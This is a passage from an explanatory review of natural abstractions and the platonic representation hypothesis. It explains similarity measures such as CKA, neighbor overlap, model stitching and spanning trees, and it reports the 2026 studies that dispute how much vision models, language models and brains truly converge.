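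One commenter reported a common view among interpretability researchers that more methods work, and give clearer results, on larger and more capable language models. Others doubted that larger models are easier to interpret. One put the lower limit at about GPT-2, a language model from 2019, arguing that anything weaker is too primitive for human intuitions about thinking to apply. On that view, a small digit network is a poor guide to what capable learners represent.

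Image models and language models each have a practical advantage for measuring natural latents. Pixels come from physical locations, so distant patches are an obvious choice of parts. Entropies are easier to estimate in language models, because tokens are discrete and the model gives a probability for every text, whereas many image generators don't give probabilities for the pictures they produce.

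### From the territory to the mind

Natural latents came out of the territory-first approach, which starts from physical systems such as the gas. Wentworth and Lorell moved their main effort away from natural latents in 2025. *The Plan − 2025 Update* calls natural latents a major foothold but lists several questions they leave open. They specify which information must pass between distant parts of a system, but do little to determine how to represent it. They may identify the variables that belong in a high-level law, such as pressure and volume, but not the law that connects them.

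They also do not provide a way to generate realistic detail from a summary. An image editor needs this because, after moving a head, it has to fill in hair, shadows and background that fit the new position.

Wentworth also asks why so many technical descriptions, from circuit diagrams to flow charts, consist of boxes joined by lines. One commenter suggested that people can't keep track of many interacting causes. Nobody draws a diagram of why methanol freezes at −98 °C rather than −96 °C, because it would need a vast number of arrows. If the commenter is right, descriptions take this form because of human limits, not because of how the world is structured.

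The mind-first approach starts from trained networks instead. Ideally, researchers would discover a general law for how patterns in the data become structures in the network, without first knowing what the patterns are. They could then take a network trained on images or video and use the law to work backwards from its structures to the abstractions in the world.

In the 2021 plan, Wentworth would have used networks to check a theory. Here, networks are also used to develop the theory, so it has to be tested on different networks or different data.

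Wentworth describes the mind-first side as much less developed. He thinks it probably needs singular learning theory, or something like it, as a foundation. That theory describes mathematically how learning depends on the shape of a network's error. He also mentions diagrams in which two routes of calculation must give the same result. When applied to networks, these have some surprising approximate solutions, including activations that are mostly zero. Neither the theory nor the diagrams explain how a network represents its environment. In 2024 he had said that sparse features, the patterns interpretability researchers most often look for, were probably far from a complete catalogue.

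### Experiments by other researchers

Several groups have tested whether networks trained on physical data recover the laws behind the data, but none measured mediation or redundancy. Lemos and colleagues (2022) trained a network on thirty years of data on the motion of the Sun, planets and major moons, and extracted Newton's law of gravitation from it. They had built a good deal of physics into the network, including Newton's second and third laws and the assumption that physics is the same in every place and direction.

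Vafa and colleagues (2025) built much less into their models. They trained transformers and other sequence models on simulated orbits, and the models predicted the next positions very accurately. When they adapted the models to new physics tasks, the models consistently failed to apply Newtonian mechanics. The force law that best fitted a transformer's predictions made no physical sense.

This is evidence against the idea that accurate prediction is enough for a network to learn the summary a physicist would choose. It is weaker evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, which concerns broadly capable learners, because predicting familiar orbits is a narrow task. A more direct test would look inside the network for an orbit's energy and angular momentum. These are good candidates for natural latents because both stay the same along the whole orbit, as energy does in the gas.

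*Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) comes closer to finding unknown abstractions. Its method searches for a simpler causal model of a system without needing an expert to propose one. The researchers applied it to a small network trained on a divisibility task and compared the factors the method found with concepts the network might be using. One concept had an average correlation of 0.80 with a discovered factor. Two others had agreement scores of 0.55 and 0.32, while the negative controls reached at most 0.14. The low scores are hard to interpret because the network may have solved the task differently, for instance with a shortcut that works only for numbers up to a million.

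The theory closest to natural latents is condensation, a theory of concepts that Sam Eisenstat published in 2025. Abram Demski's review, *Condensation*, describes the theory's goals and methods as similar to Wentworth's. In this theory, a representation is a list of concepts, each with a scope, which is the set of observations the concept is about. To answer a question about some observations, one must read every concept whose scope includes any of them. A good representation minimizes the number of bits read for every question.

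*elementary condensation* illustrates this with three words. A coin toss decides whether they name animals or tools, and each word is then one of two from that topic, such as "cat" or "dog". Storing each word separately takes 2 bits per word, so a question about two words takes 4 bits. If the topic is stored once, with all three words as its scope, the same question takes 1 bit for the topic and 1 for each of the two words, a total of 3, the least possible. The topic is also an exact natural latent, because any one word reveals it and the words are independent once it is known.

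The experimenter trained a tiny transformer on this data, and a weighted sum of its activations recovered the topic perfectly. The experiment then moved to larger tests, comparing three ways of extracting yes-or-no concepts from activations:

- a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary
- principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which activations vary most
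- random directions, as a control

Each concept's scope was the set of tokens with which it shared information. On artificial data with seven planted concepts, the sparse autoencoder closed 86% of the gap between the score for separate storage and the best possible score. It scored best when each concept was "on" 15% of the time, which was the true rate, although the scoring did not use that rate. On the openings of children's stories, the sparse autoencoder scored better than PCA, and PCA scored better than random directions, in both a small transformer and GPT-2 small. The sparse autoencoder's top concept responded to "once upon a time there was a".

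The experimenter expected the sparse autoencoder to outperform PCA again on lists of several random words in which the first word reappears at the end, but PCA did clearly better. The shared concept was which of 50 words had been repeated, and each method had four yes-or-no concepts to encode it. Each of the sparse autoencoder's concepts was on for only one word, so all four were off 92% of the time and together carried only about 0.56 bits. PCA's concepts were each on for about 20% of the words, and four such concepts can carry up to 2.9 bits.

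The experiment was a real test in that the result went against what the experimenter expected, but it tested methods for extracting concepts more than the theory of concepts. On random passages from the web, none of the methods did noticeably better than storing each token separately. The experimenter suggested that fixed positions were the wrong way to divide such text, and that phrases or clauses might work better. The control used random directions in a trained network, so the comparison doesn't show how an untrained network would score.

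The experimenter knew of no earlier calculation of the condensation score. The experiment did not test Eisenstat's main theorem, which implies that any two representations with good enough scores contain roughly the same concepts with the same scopes. One could begin to test the theorem by training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and checking whether their concepts and scopes agree.

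## Measuring whether different networks represent data alike

Researchers can also compare separately trained networks without first defining what a concept is, and those in machine learning have done so for years, mostly for reasons unrelated to alignment. Their results are relevant to the claim that many kinds of learner arrive at roughly the same abstractions.

The simplest approach, giving two networks the same picture and comparing their activations neuron by neuron, doesn't reliably show whether they represent data alike. The networks may have different numbers of neurons, and even if they share a design, nothing in training makes neuron 12 of one correspond to neuron 12 of the other. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with the weights attached to them, doesn't change a network's output, but a neuron-by-neuron comparison would still find a difference between the original network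 and the swapped copy.

A useful measure therefore has to ignore some differences. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, chose to ignore whether the activations are rotated, reflected or all multiplied by the same number. Rotations and reflections include reordering the neurons. The next layer's weights could also undo any other reversible linear change, such as stretching one direction tenfold. But a measure that ignored all such changes would generally give the same score to all layers with at least as many neurons as test inputs. It would also miss real agreement, because the activations of networks trained from different random weights tend to vary most along similar directions.

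The usual solution is to compare relationships between inputs. Suppose one network represents a cat as (1, 0), a dog as (0.8, 0.6) and a truck as (0, 1), while another represents them as (0, 1), (−0.6, 0.8) and (−1, 0). No activation matches the one in the same position in the other network. But the dot products, calculated by multiplying two inputs' activations position by position and adding the results, do match. In both networks, they are 0.8 for cat and dog, 0.6 for dog and truck, and 0 for cat and truck, because the second network's activations are the first's rotated by a quarter turn.

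### Centered kernel alignment and neighbor overlap

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) compares two whole tables of dot products. First, one subtracts from each neuron's activations their average over the inputs. Let Kᵢⱼ then be the dot product of inputs i and j in one network, and Lᵢⱼ the same for the other. Summing over all pairs of inputs,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

The result is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if no neuron in one network is correlated with any neuron in the other.

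Mutual nearest-neighbor overlap depends only on which inputs are closest together. For each of n inputs, one finds the k nearest other inputs in each network. If Aᵢ and Bᵢ are the two sets of neighbors for input i,

overlap = (1/n) × Σ |Aᵢ ∩ Bᵢ| / k

This example uses five pictures, k = 2, and two networks with one activation each. Network A roughly separates animals from vehicles, and network B roughly sorts by size.

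| Picture | Activation in A | Activation in B | Nearest two in A | Nearest two in B | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0 | 0 | dog, horse | dog, bicycle | 1 |
| Dog | 1 | 2 | cat, horse | cat, bicycle | 1 |
| Horse | 3 | 6 | dog, cat | bicycle, dog | 1 |
| Bicycle | 7 | 5 | truck, horse | horse, dog | 1 |
| Truck | 9 | 12 | bicycle, horse | horse, bicycle | 2 |

The networks share 6 of 10 neighbors, so the overlap is 0.6. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) prove in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that unrelated representations overlap by k/(n − 1) on average, which is 0.5 here, so 0.6 is barely above chance. With one activation per network, CKA is the squared correlation, 63²/(60 × 84) = 0.79.

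If network B's activation for the truck were 100 instead of 12, every picture would keep the same neighbors and the overlap would stay at 0.6, but CKA would fall to 0.56. CKA is sensitive to all distances, including those between very different pictures, while neighbor overlap ignores how far away a picture is if it isn't one of the nearest neighbors.

Model stitching tests whether one network can use another's activations. Researchers run the early layers of the first network, pass their output through a small trained adapter, and feed the result into the later layers of the second. *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) recommends this over similarity scores. In *Model Stitching* (2023), however, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues suspect that an adapter can succeed by producing activations that are quite different from the second network's own but happen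 to work.

### The platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that neural networks are converging on one shared statistical model of reality, even when they learn from different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Training data, such as photographs and sentences, are like those shadows, and the hypothesis is that more capable networks come closer to modeling the reality behind them.

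Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why different networks come to represent data alike. One is that networks now learn more tasks. Each task rules out representations that cannot support it, so fewer remain when a network must do many tasks well. They count predicting the next word of arbitrary text as a large set of tasks.

Another cause of similar representations is capacity. If a best representation exists, two small networks may both be unable to express it and learn different substitutes, while two large ones can both get close to it. But a large network can also produce the same outputs in many needlessly complicated ways. The remaining cause is a bias toward simple solutions, which steers networks away from these. Deep networks have this bias even without an explicit penalty for complexity, and Huh and colleagues propose that it is stronger in larger networks.

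They also worked out one form the shared model could take. Consider a network that learns to distinguish pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs matched at random. If training succeeds completely, the dot product of two observations a and b is

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))] + constant

Suppose two events each have a probability of 1%, and the probability of both occurring close together is 0.5%. Dividing this by the product of their individual probabilities gives 0.005/0.0001 = 50, whose natural logarithm is 3.9. These probabilities are the same whether the events are photographed or described in words, so a vision network and a language network would end up with the same dot products, apart from the constant.

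This argument requires every event to have exactly one image and one description, each of which identifies it. Real data don't meet this condition. The sentence "I believe in the freedom of speech" is hard to convey in a photograph, and no description captures everything about watching a solar eclipse. Still, Huh and colleagues found rough agreement in a simple case. They arranged colors by how often the colors occur near each other in photographs, and separately by how language models represent the words for them. Both arrangements resembled a standard map of how similar colors look to people.

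### The original experiments

Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models, using neighbor overlap with k = 10 on 1,000 photographs of places. They also counted how many of 19 image-classification tasks each model solved, treating a task as solved if the model reached at least 80% of the best model's performance. Models that solved many tasks were more similar to each other than models that solved few were.

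The mix of models makes this result hard to interpret. Of the 78 models, 61 were ResNets, an older type of image network, and nearly all of these differed in their training images, some of which were synthetic. The weaker models may have differed from one another because of their training images rather than because they were weak.

The better-known experiment compared vision models with language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families. Huh and colleagues gave the vision models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave the language models the captions. They then checked whether pictures that were neighbors in a vision model had captions that were neighbors in a language model. For each pair of models, they reported the score of the best-matching pair of layers.

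The better a language model was at predicting text, the more similar its representations were to those of the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Similarity was highest with CLIP, a vision model trained on images together with text, and lower with versions of CLIP fine-tuned to classify images. Longer captions also raised the scores, as one would expect if short captions leave out much of what a picture contains.

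The highest score was only 0.16, meaning that on average fewer than two of a picture's ten nearest neighbors were also neighbors of its caption. The chance level for any one pair of layers is about 0.01 by Gröger and colleagues' formula, although choosing the best pair raises it. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 reflects strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

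They first tried CKA and found only a very weak trend, even among models of the same kind. They preferred neighbor overlap partly because the exact similarity between unrelated things, such as an orange and Bill Gates, may not matter. That argument is reasonable, but they settled on the measure after seeing some results. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) note in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* that the trend with capability is limited to neighbor overlap.

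### Translation without paired examples

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a stronger claim on text-embedding models, which turn each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that passages with similar meanings have similar embeddings. They conjectured that if two of these models have the same training objective, a translator between their embeddings can be learned without any passage that both models have embedded.

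For each pair of models, Jha and colleagues embedded a million Wikipedia passages with one model and a different million with the other. Their method, vec2vec, maps both sets of embeddings into a shared space and back out. During training, a second network tries to distinguish translated embeddings from genuine ones, and vec2vec learns to make them indistinguishable. vec2vec also learns to recover the original embedding after translating it into the other model's space and back, and to preserve the similarities between passages. When any one of these three parts of the training was removed, the translator they examined most closely never found the right passage.

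They tested the translations on new passages in batches of 8,192. These are the results for translating from a model called GTE to one called GTR, which is built on a different type of network:

| Method | Average cosine similarity to the correct embedding | Correct passage is the closest | Average rank of the correct passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No translation | 0.04 | 0% | 4,084 |
| Optimal transport | 0.70 | 0% | 3,064 |
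| vec2vec | 0.75 | 91% | 2.6 |

Cosine similarity is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones. Optimal transport matches two sets of embeddings as a whole, and Jha and colleagues made its task easier by supplying the set of possible answers. Its similarity of 0.70 is almost as high as vec2vec's, yet it never picked out the right passage. Matching accuracy is therefore much better evidence than similarity.

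Across all pairs built on different types of text network, vec2vec found the right passage 82% to 100% of the time. For pairs built on the same type, the embeddings were similar enough that picking the closest one without translation worked at least 99% of the time.

If two models arranged passages in unrelated ways, comparing the shapes of the two sets would not reveal which passages correspond. Success without paired examples is therefore stronger evidence of shared structure than an overlap score of 0.16. But the shared structure was much less useful on unfamiliar material. With medical records, accuracy between different types of network ranged from 1% to 60%. When one of the two models was CLIP, it ranged from 0% to 72%. The method also needs a lot of data. Accuracy from GTE to GTR fell to 1% when the researchers used only 10,000 GTE embeddings.

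All the models except CLIP learned from text alone, and all of them learned to place similar passages close together. The natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts agreement between learners with different tasks, which this experiment mostly did not test.

### Comparisons with the human brain

The human brain differs more from a language model than any other network does. In *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025), Shen, Zhao and colleagues used CKA to measure how similar 594 vision models and 36 language models were to brain scans of people looking at photographs. The scans were made with functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks blood flow as a sign of activity.

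Models with higher benchmark scores were more similar to the brain, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. Because these figures describe the trend across models, a correlation of 0.89 is possible even if every model is only slightly similar to the brain. Layer width may explain part of the trend. Larger models usually have wider layers, and Gröger and colleagues show that wider layers get higher CKA scores even when the representations are unrelated.

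Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2025), in *High-level visual representations in the human brain*, used scans of eight people who each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 scenes. They gave captions of the scenes to a language model trained only on text, and found that weighted sums of its activations predicted brain activity across much of the visual system. Whole captions predicted this activity better than lists of the objects in the scene. They could also use a person's brain activity to choose a suitable caption from a list of 3.1 million.

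This resembles Huh and colleagues' comparison of pictures with captions, with a brain in place of the vision model. Doerig and colleagues mention that the participants may have silently described the scenes to themselves, which would make a match with language less surprising. The language model had also been trained further, partly on captions from the same collection, to give similar embeddings to different captions of the same scene.

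Evidence is mixed on whether larger language models match brain activity more closely. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, reviewed 25 fMRI studies and concluded that larger models tend to match better. But in one of those studies, Lin and colleagues found that this advantage shrank or reversed when they compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and width.

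In *Larger language models better align with neural representations of natural language*, Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) recorded directly from the brains of ten epilepsy patients, rather than using fMRI, while the patients listened to a 30-minute podcast. They used models with 82 million to 70 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict the signal at 160 electrodes. Larger models predicted it more accurately, even after the researchers reduced every model's activations to the same number of values. A trained small model also predicted it more accurately than an untrained copy.

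The improvement leveled off at around 7 billion parameters. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) also reports no consistent gain between about 7 billion and 14 billion. If models kept getting closer to the representation that brains use as they became more capable, we would expect the gain to continue, although noise in the recordings also limits the highest possible score.

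Most of these studies fit a weighted sum of a model's activations to the response at each point in the brain. A good fit means the model contains information that predicts the brain's response, but the two may still organize that information differently. They can also differ on particular kinds of information, such as word order, which is the subject of *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*. In Doerig and colleagues' study, scrambling a caption barely changed the language model's embedding of it.

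### World models

A world model predicts how an environment will change after a given action. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models*, tested whether learning to predict the same environment leads such models to form similar representations. They built seven world models, each with a different vision network that turned images into activations. They kept the vision networks fixed and, in each model, trained a separate network, the predictor, to forecast the next image's activations from recent ones and the chosen action. All the predictors had the same basic design and trained on five simulated tasks, such as moving through a maze and pushing a block.

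Four of the vision networks were versions of DINOv2, which learns from images without labels. The others were SigLIP, which learns to match images with captions; MAE, which learns to fill in missing parts of images; and a ResNet. Li and colleagues used the predictor for the smallest DINOv2 as a reference and measured the other predictors' neighbor overlap with it during training. The overlap rose on most tasks for SigLIP and MAE but stayed low for the ResNet.

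The predictors could have inherited this similarity from the vision networks. To check, Li and colleagues compared the vision networks with each other, then did the same for the predictors after one pass through the training data and after ten. The overlap was usually lower among the predictors after one pass than among the vision networks, then often rose by the tenth. Over the same period, the predictors generally did not become more similar to their own vision networks, so they were not returning to the original representation. With longer training, the overlap sometimes rose and sometimes fell.

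Li and colleagues attribute the ResNet's low scores to its design, since the other six vision networks are transformers. But the model built on the ResNet was also the worst at planning on most of the tasks, succeeding in 26% of attempts at pushing the block, against 68% to 90% for the others. Under the platonic representation hypothesis, a weak model should be less similar to strong ones whatever its design. An experiment with a single ResNet can't distinguish between these explanations.

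They also stitched the first three layers of one predictor to the last three of another, training only small adapters. The table gives the share of attempts in which the combined model reached its goal.

| First three layers | Last three layers | Maze | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | SigLIP | 90% | 62% |
| DINOv2 | MAE | 84% | 42% |
| SigLIP | DINOv2 | 76% | 64% |
| SigLIP | MAE | 88% | 50% |
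| MAE | DINOv2 | 74% | 2% |
| MAE | SigLIP | 72% | 0% |

On their own, the DINOv2 and SigLIP models always succeeded in the maze, and in 90% and 86% of attempts at the wall task, which involves getting past a wall. Stitching therefore lowered their success rates relatively little in the maze and considerably more in the wall task. The near-total failures with MAE's early layers show that the adapters could not make just any pair of networks work together. MAE's later layers did much better with activations from DINOv2 or SigLIP than those models' later layers did with activations from MAE. Li and colleagues attribute this to MAE, the weakest of the three at planning in the wall task, lacking information that the other two needed and that no adapter could restore.

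## How much of the measured convergence is real, and what it shows about abstraction

Unrelated representations can also get high similarity scores, and these scores tend to be higher in larger networks. Larger networks are usually more capable too, so a score that rises with capability may partly reflect size. In 2026, several groups tried to separate real agreement from agreement by chance. They disagree about how much of the agreement is real, partly because they measured different things.

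### Similarity by chance

The effect of width is clearest in centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two networks' tables of dot products between the activations for each pair of inputs. If two layers have d neurons each and every activation is an independent random number, their CKA for n inputs averages about d/(n + d). With the 1,024 captioned pictures that Huh and colleagues used, the average is 0.11 for 128 neurons, 0.50 for 1,024 and 0.80 for 4,096. In a wide layer, the random activations for any two inputs are nearly perpendicular, so each table has large numbers on its diagonal and small ones everywhere else, and the two tables look alike even though the activations are unrelated. Real activations vary along fewer directions than random numbers do, so their chance level is lower, but it also tends to rise with width.

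Neighbor overlap mostly avoids this problem, because its chance level does not depend on width.

Deeper networks can also score higher by chance, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match. Two networks with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs of layers. If an unrelated pair has a 1% chance of exceeding some score, at least one of 100 independent pairs will exceed it 63% of the time. Neighboring layers are similar, so the 768 pairs amount to fewer than 768 independent tries, but deeper networks still get more tries than shallow ones.

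Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects with a permutation test. They shuffle the captions so that each picture gets a random one. The activations are the same as before, but any remaining similarity is due to chance. They then repeat the whole analysis, including the search for the best pair of layers, using the same shuffle for every layer. After many shuffles, they set a threshold τ that only about 5% of the chance scores exceed. The corrected score is

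corrected score = (observed score − τ) / (1 − τ)

or zero if the observed score is below τ. An observed CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1.

They applied this to 204 pairs, each made up of a vision model and a language model, using Huh and colleagues' pictures and captions. The table shows how strongly each measure correlates with the language model's capability. The Procrustes measure is how closely one set of activations fits the other after the best possible rotation.

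| Measure | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Neighbor overlap | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

A version of CKA that gives weight only to nearby inputs showed no agreement after the correction. The models therefore agree on which inputs are close together, but not on how close they are. Gröger and colleagues propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which holds that networks converge on which inputs are neighbors. This claim is weaker than convergence on a complete model of reality, because networks can share neighbors without sharing the rest of such a model.

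### Neighbors in larger collections

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that ten neighbors out of 1,024 pictures, about 1%, can show detailed agreement. A picture's nearest neighbors may be only loosely similar to it, and two models may pick the same ones because the collection contains nothing closer. They tested this by searching for neighbors in larger collections, using the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA.

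| Size of collection | Overlap of nearest 10 | Overlap of nearest 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 0.135 | 0.058 |
| 15 million | 0.008 | 0.001 |

Pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still overlapped by 0.35 to 0.62 in the large collections. But a picture and its caption lead to different neighbors when there are more items to choose from. Given a photograph of a car and its caption, the vision model may find a car in the same pose, while the language model finds a caption about the same make of car.

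When Koepke and colleagues kept the number of neighbors at 1% of the collection as it grew, the overlap hardly changed. The link between overlap and capability also depended on the number of neighbors. Among a million pictures, stronger language models matched DINOv2 better on the nearest 10,000 but not on the nearest ten. So Koepke and colleagues use "coarse" for the same agreement that Gröger and colleagues call "local".

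Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, try to explain why these studies disagree. They treat each measure as a test that a pair of models can pass or fail, and order the tests by strictness. Models that agree on every distance also agree on the order of the distances, and models that agree on the order have the same neighbors. The reverse doesn't hold. Comparing the ten nearest neighbors is a stricter test in a larger collection, because the tenth neighbor is closer. When they increased a collection from 256 to 16,384 photographs, the overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 to 0.0085. It barely changed for copies of a language model trained from different random starting weights.

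This confirms the fall that Koepke and colleagues measured, but also shows that networks can share a good deal of coarse structure despite it. The fall is still a problem for the platonic representation hypothesis, because networks that had reached the same model of reality would agree at every scale.

Short captions could also explain the low overlap. Koepke and colleagues tested this with machine-written captions of up to 500 words for images from ImageNet, a set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. Longer captions increased the agreement between vision and language models, but the gains stopped at 100 to 250 words. CKA between a vision model and a language model then reached 83% to 92% of its level between two vision models, while a stricter measure, the rank correlation between the two models' distances, reached only 51% to 58%.

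They conclude that both kinds of model record fine detail but arrange it differently. One of their results fits this less well. As a share of the level for vision models, agreement was about as high within classes as between them. Within a single class, where only finer details differ, the rank correlation reached 77% to 85% of that level. For class averages, which contain no fine detail, it reached 84% (0.79 against 0.94).

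Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the original trend continues in stronger language models. They tested 55 and looked at those that beat the strongest model in the original study on at least one benchmark. On tests of reasoning and knowledge, the old trend line predicted these models' similarity to DINOv2 worse than guessing their average would have. On tests of next-word prediction and common sense, the trend partly continued. Each comparison kept the vision model fixed, but the similarity leveled off with all four sizes of DINOv2. This is the closest thing to a test of the platonic representation hypothesis on new models, and the result is mixed at best.

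### Spanning trees and distances

Neighbor overlap is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. When one keeps its trend and the other loses it, either difference could be the reason. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates these differences by adding a global measure that ignores distances. It uses the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that connects every input. Repeatedly adding the shortest link that joins two separate groups produces this tree.

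In the earlier example with five pictures, each network has a single activation, so its tree links the pictures in order of that activation. Network A's links are cat–dog, dog–horse, horse–bicycle and bicycle–truck. Network B's links are cat–dog, dog–bicycle, bicycle–horse and horse–truck. The trees share two of their four links, an overlap of 0.5.

On the same 204 pairs of models, tree overlap stayed above chance after the correction and generally rose with model size. You et al. then weighted each shared neighbor or link by how closely the two models agreed on its length. A shared link counts for exp(−|ln r|/t), where r is the ratio of the two lengths and t is the tolerance. When one length is 10% greater than the other, the link counts for 0.91 at t = 1, 0.39 at t = 0.1 and almost nothing at t = 0.01.

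| Tolerance t | Neighbor overlap that remains | Tree overlap that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 83% |
| 0.1 | 39% | 35% |
| 0.01 | 6% | 6% |

The scores have to fall as t shrinks, so we can learn little from the fall alone. The trend with model size also flattened for both neighbors and trees, which is more informative. You et al. conclude that networks converge both locally and globally on which inputs are related, but much less on distances.

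Shi and colleagues found that the tree is a less global measure than it seems. The tree always links each input to its nearest neighbor, because that is the input's shortest link. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those that two trees shared. The remaining links matched more often than chance would predict, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that the match improves with model size. The trees' evidence for global convergence is therefore mostly evidence about nearest neighbors.

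### Does the correction remove too much?

Shi and colleagues also question how Gröger and colleagues corrected CKA. If one shuffles the inputs to one of two layers, their average CKA is

chance CKA = √(D₁ × D₂) / (n − 1)

Here D₁ and D₂ are the layers' effective dimensions, roughly the number of directions along which each layer's activations vary substantially. With 1,024 inputs, the chance level is 0.02 if both layers have effective dimension 20 and 0.20 if both have effective dimension 200.

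The correction uses the highest-scoring pair of layers in each shuffle, so the threshold depends on the pair with the highest chance level, even if the best real match is between other layers. This can reverse the order of two models. For example, if a small model has a best CKA of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, and a larger one has 0.55 and 0.35, their corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.31.

Shi and colleagues measured how CKA changes with size within four families of language models. The table gives rank correlations, averaged over vision models.

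| Family | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had only three sizes each, so chance could easily produce their trends. Shi and colleagues had predicted a drop for Pythia before running the test, but it didn't happen, which they explain by Pythia's raw score growing faster than its threshold. They also tried a version of CKA with a chance level of zero for every pair of layers. With that version, the correction changed the trend by at most 0.06 in any family. Gröger and colleagues have therefore shown that a rise in raw CKA is poor evidence of global convergence, but whether such convergence occurs remains open.

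The trend in neighbor overlap survived the correction, but it can depend on a preprocessing step. Huh and colleagues cut off extreme activations before scaling each input's activations to the same length. At BLOOMZ's middle layers, the correlation between overlap and model size was 0.84 with the cutoff and −0.92 without it. The trend in CKA reversed in the same way.

### Shared attributes

Bangachev and colleagues propose a reason networks might agree on neighbors but not on distances. In their model, each input has a few attributes from a long list, and a network represents the input as a weighted sum of one direction per attribute, plus noise. Every network uses the same attributes for a given input, but each has its own weights and directions.

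Suppose a cat and a dog share the attributes "animal" and "furry", while a cat and a fish share only "animal". One network may add 1 to the similarity for each shared attribute, giving 2 for cat and dog and 1 for cat and fish. Another may add 4 for "furry" and 1 for any other shared attribute, giving 5 and 1. In both networks the cat is more similar to the dog than to the fish, but by different amounts.

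To test the model, Bangachev and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to extract candidate attributes from 30 representations. The overlap was usually higher for these attributes than for the original activations, especially between vision and language. They also found that language models and text-embedding models agree more on common words than on rare ones. The size of this effect is consistent with noise that shrinks with the square root of a word's frequency, as it would if networks were estimating the same quantities from samples of different sizes.

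Shi and colleagues tested a simpler explanation, that one network only stretches or compresses the other's distances while keeping their order. Allowing any such change explained only about 0.1% more of the mismatch than a straight-line fit. Differences in attribute weights could still explain the mismatch, since they can change the order of distant inputs too.

Bangachev and colleagues also dispute the explanation of the width effect, arguing that real activations are far from random. They found that attribute directions interfere less with each other in wider layers, which would increase real agreement between wider networks. This doesn't undermine the permutation test, which shuffles real activations without assuming they are random. Wider networks may agree more both by chance and because their attribute directions interfere less.

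### Shared training data

Abstraction theorists don't appear to have published a response to the 2026 disputes. In a short summary of the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth appeals to science rather than convergence, arguing that small summaries must often suffice for science to work as it does. Some readers do cite convergence. One commenter, usually critical of agent foundations, made an exception for natural abstractions research, partly because of evidence for the platonic representation hypothesis.

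That inference needs several further premises, including that the networks converged independently. The vision models learned from photographs people took, and the language models from text people wrote. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see, and people point them at things they find interesting. If a vision model and a language model both separate dogs from chairs, the common cause could be the way people photograph and describe things. Adding satellite images and medical scans would broaden the data, but people also designed the satellites and scanners and chose where to point them.

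The best reply is that DINOv2 learned from images without captions or labels, yet its coarse groupings still resemble those of models that learned from text. It therefore learned something like human categories from pixels without being given the words for them. A supporter of the hypothesis can add that people are learners too, so if the hypothesis is true, human categories come from the same structure in the world, and we should expect traces of them in the data.

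Given this reply, the evidence fits the hypothesis, but it also fits the rival view that networks pick up human categories from what people choose to photograph. More data brings networks closer together on either view, so the result about common words doesn't decide between them. A better test would compare networks trained on data that nobody selected by human categories, such as footage from cameras at random locations or simulations of unfamiliar physical systems.

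### Agreement between networks and agreement with the world

Two networks can agree and both be wrong. If both learned from photographs in which wolves nearly always stand in snow, they may both place a husky in snow among the wolves, and their neighbor overlap for that image could be perfect.

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) connect this to what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a brain state occurs when a person sees a dog, and occasionally when the person sees a horse in poor light. The state could mean "dog" and sometimes be mistaken, or it could mean "dog or horse in poor light" and always be right. The correlations between the state and the animals fit both interpretations. Finding the same correlations in a second system doesn't show which interpretation is correct, so similarity scores can't show what either network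 represents.

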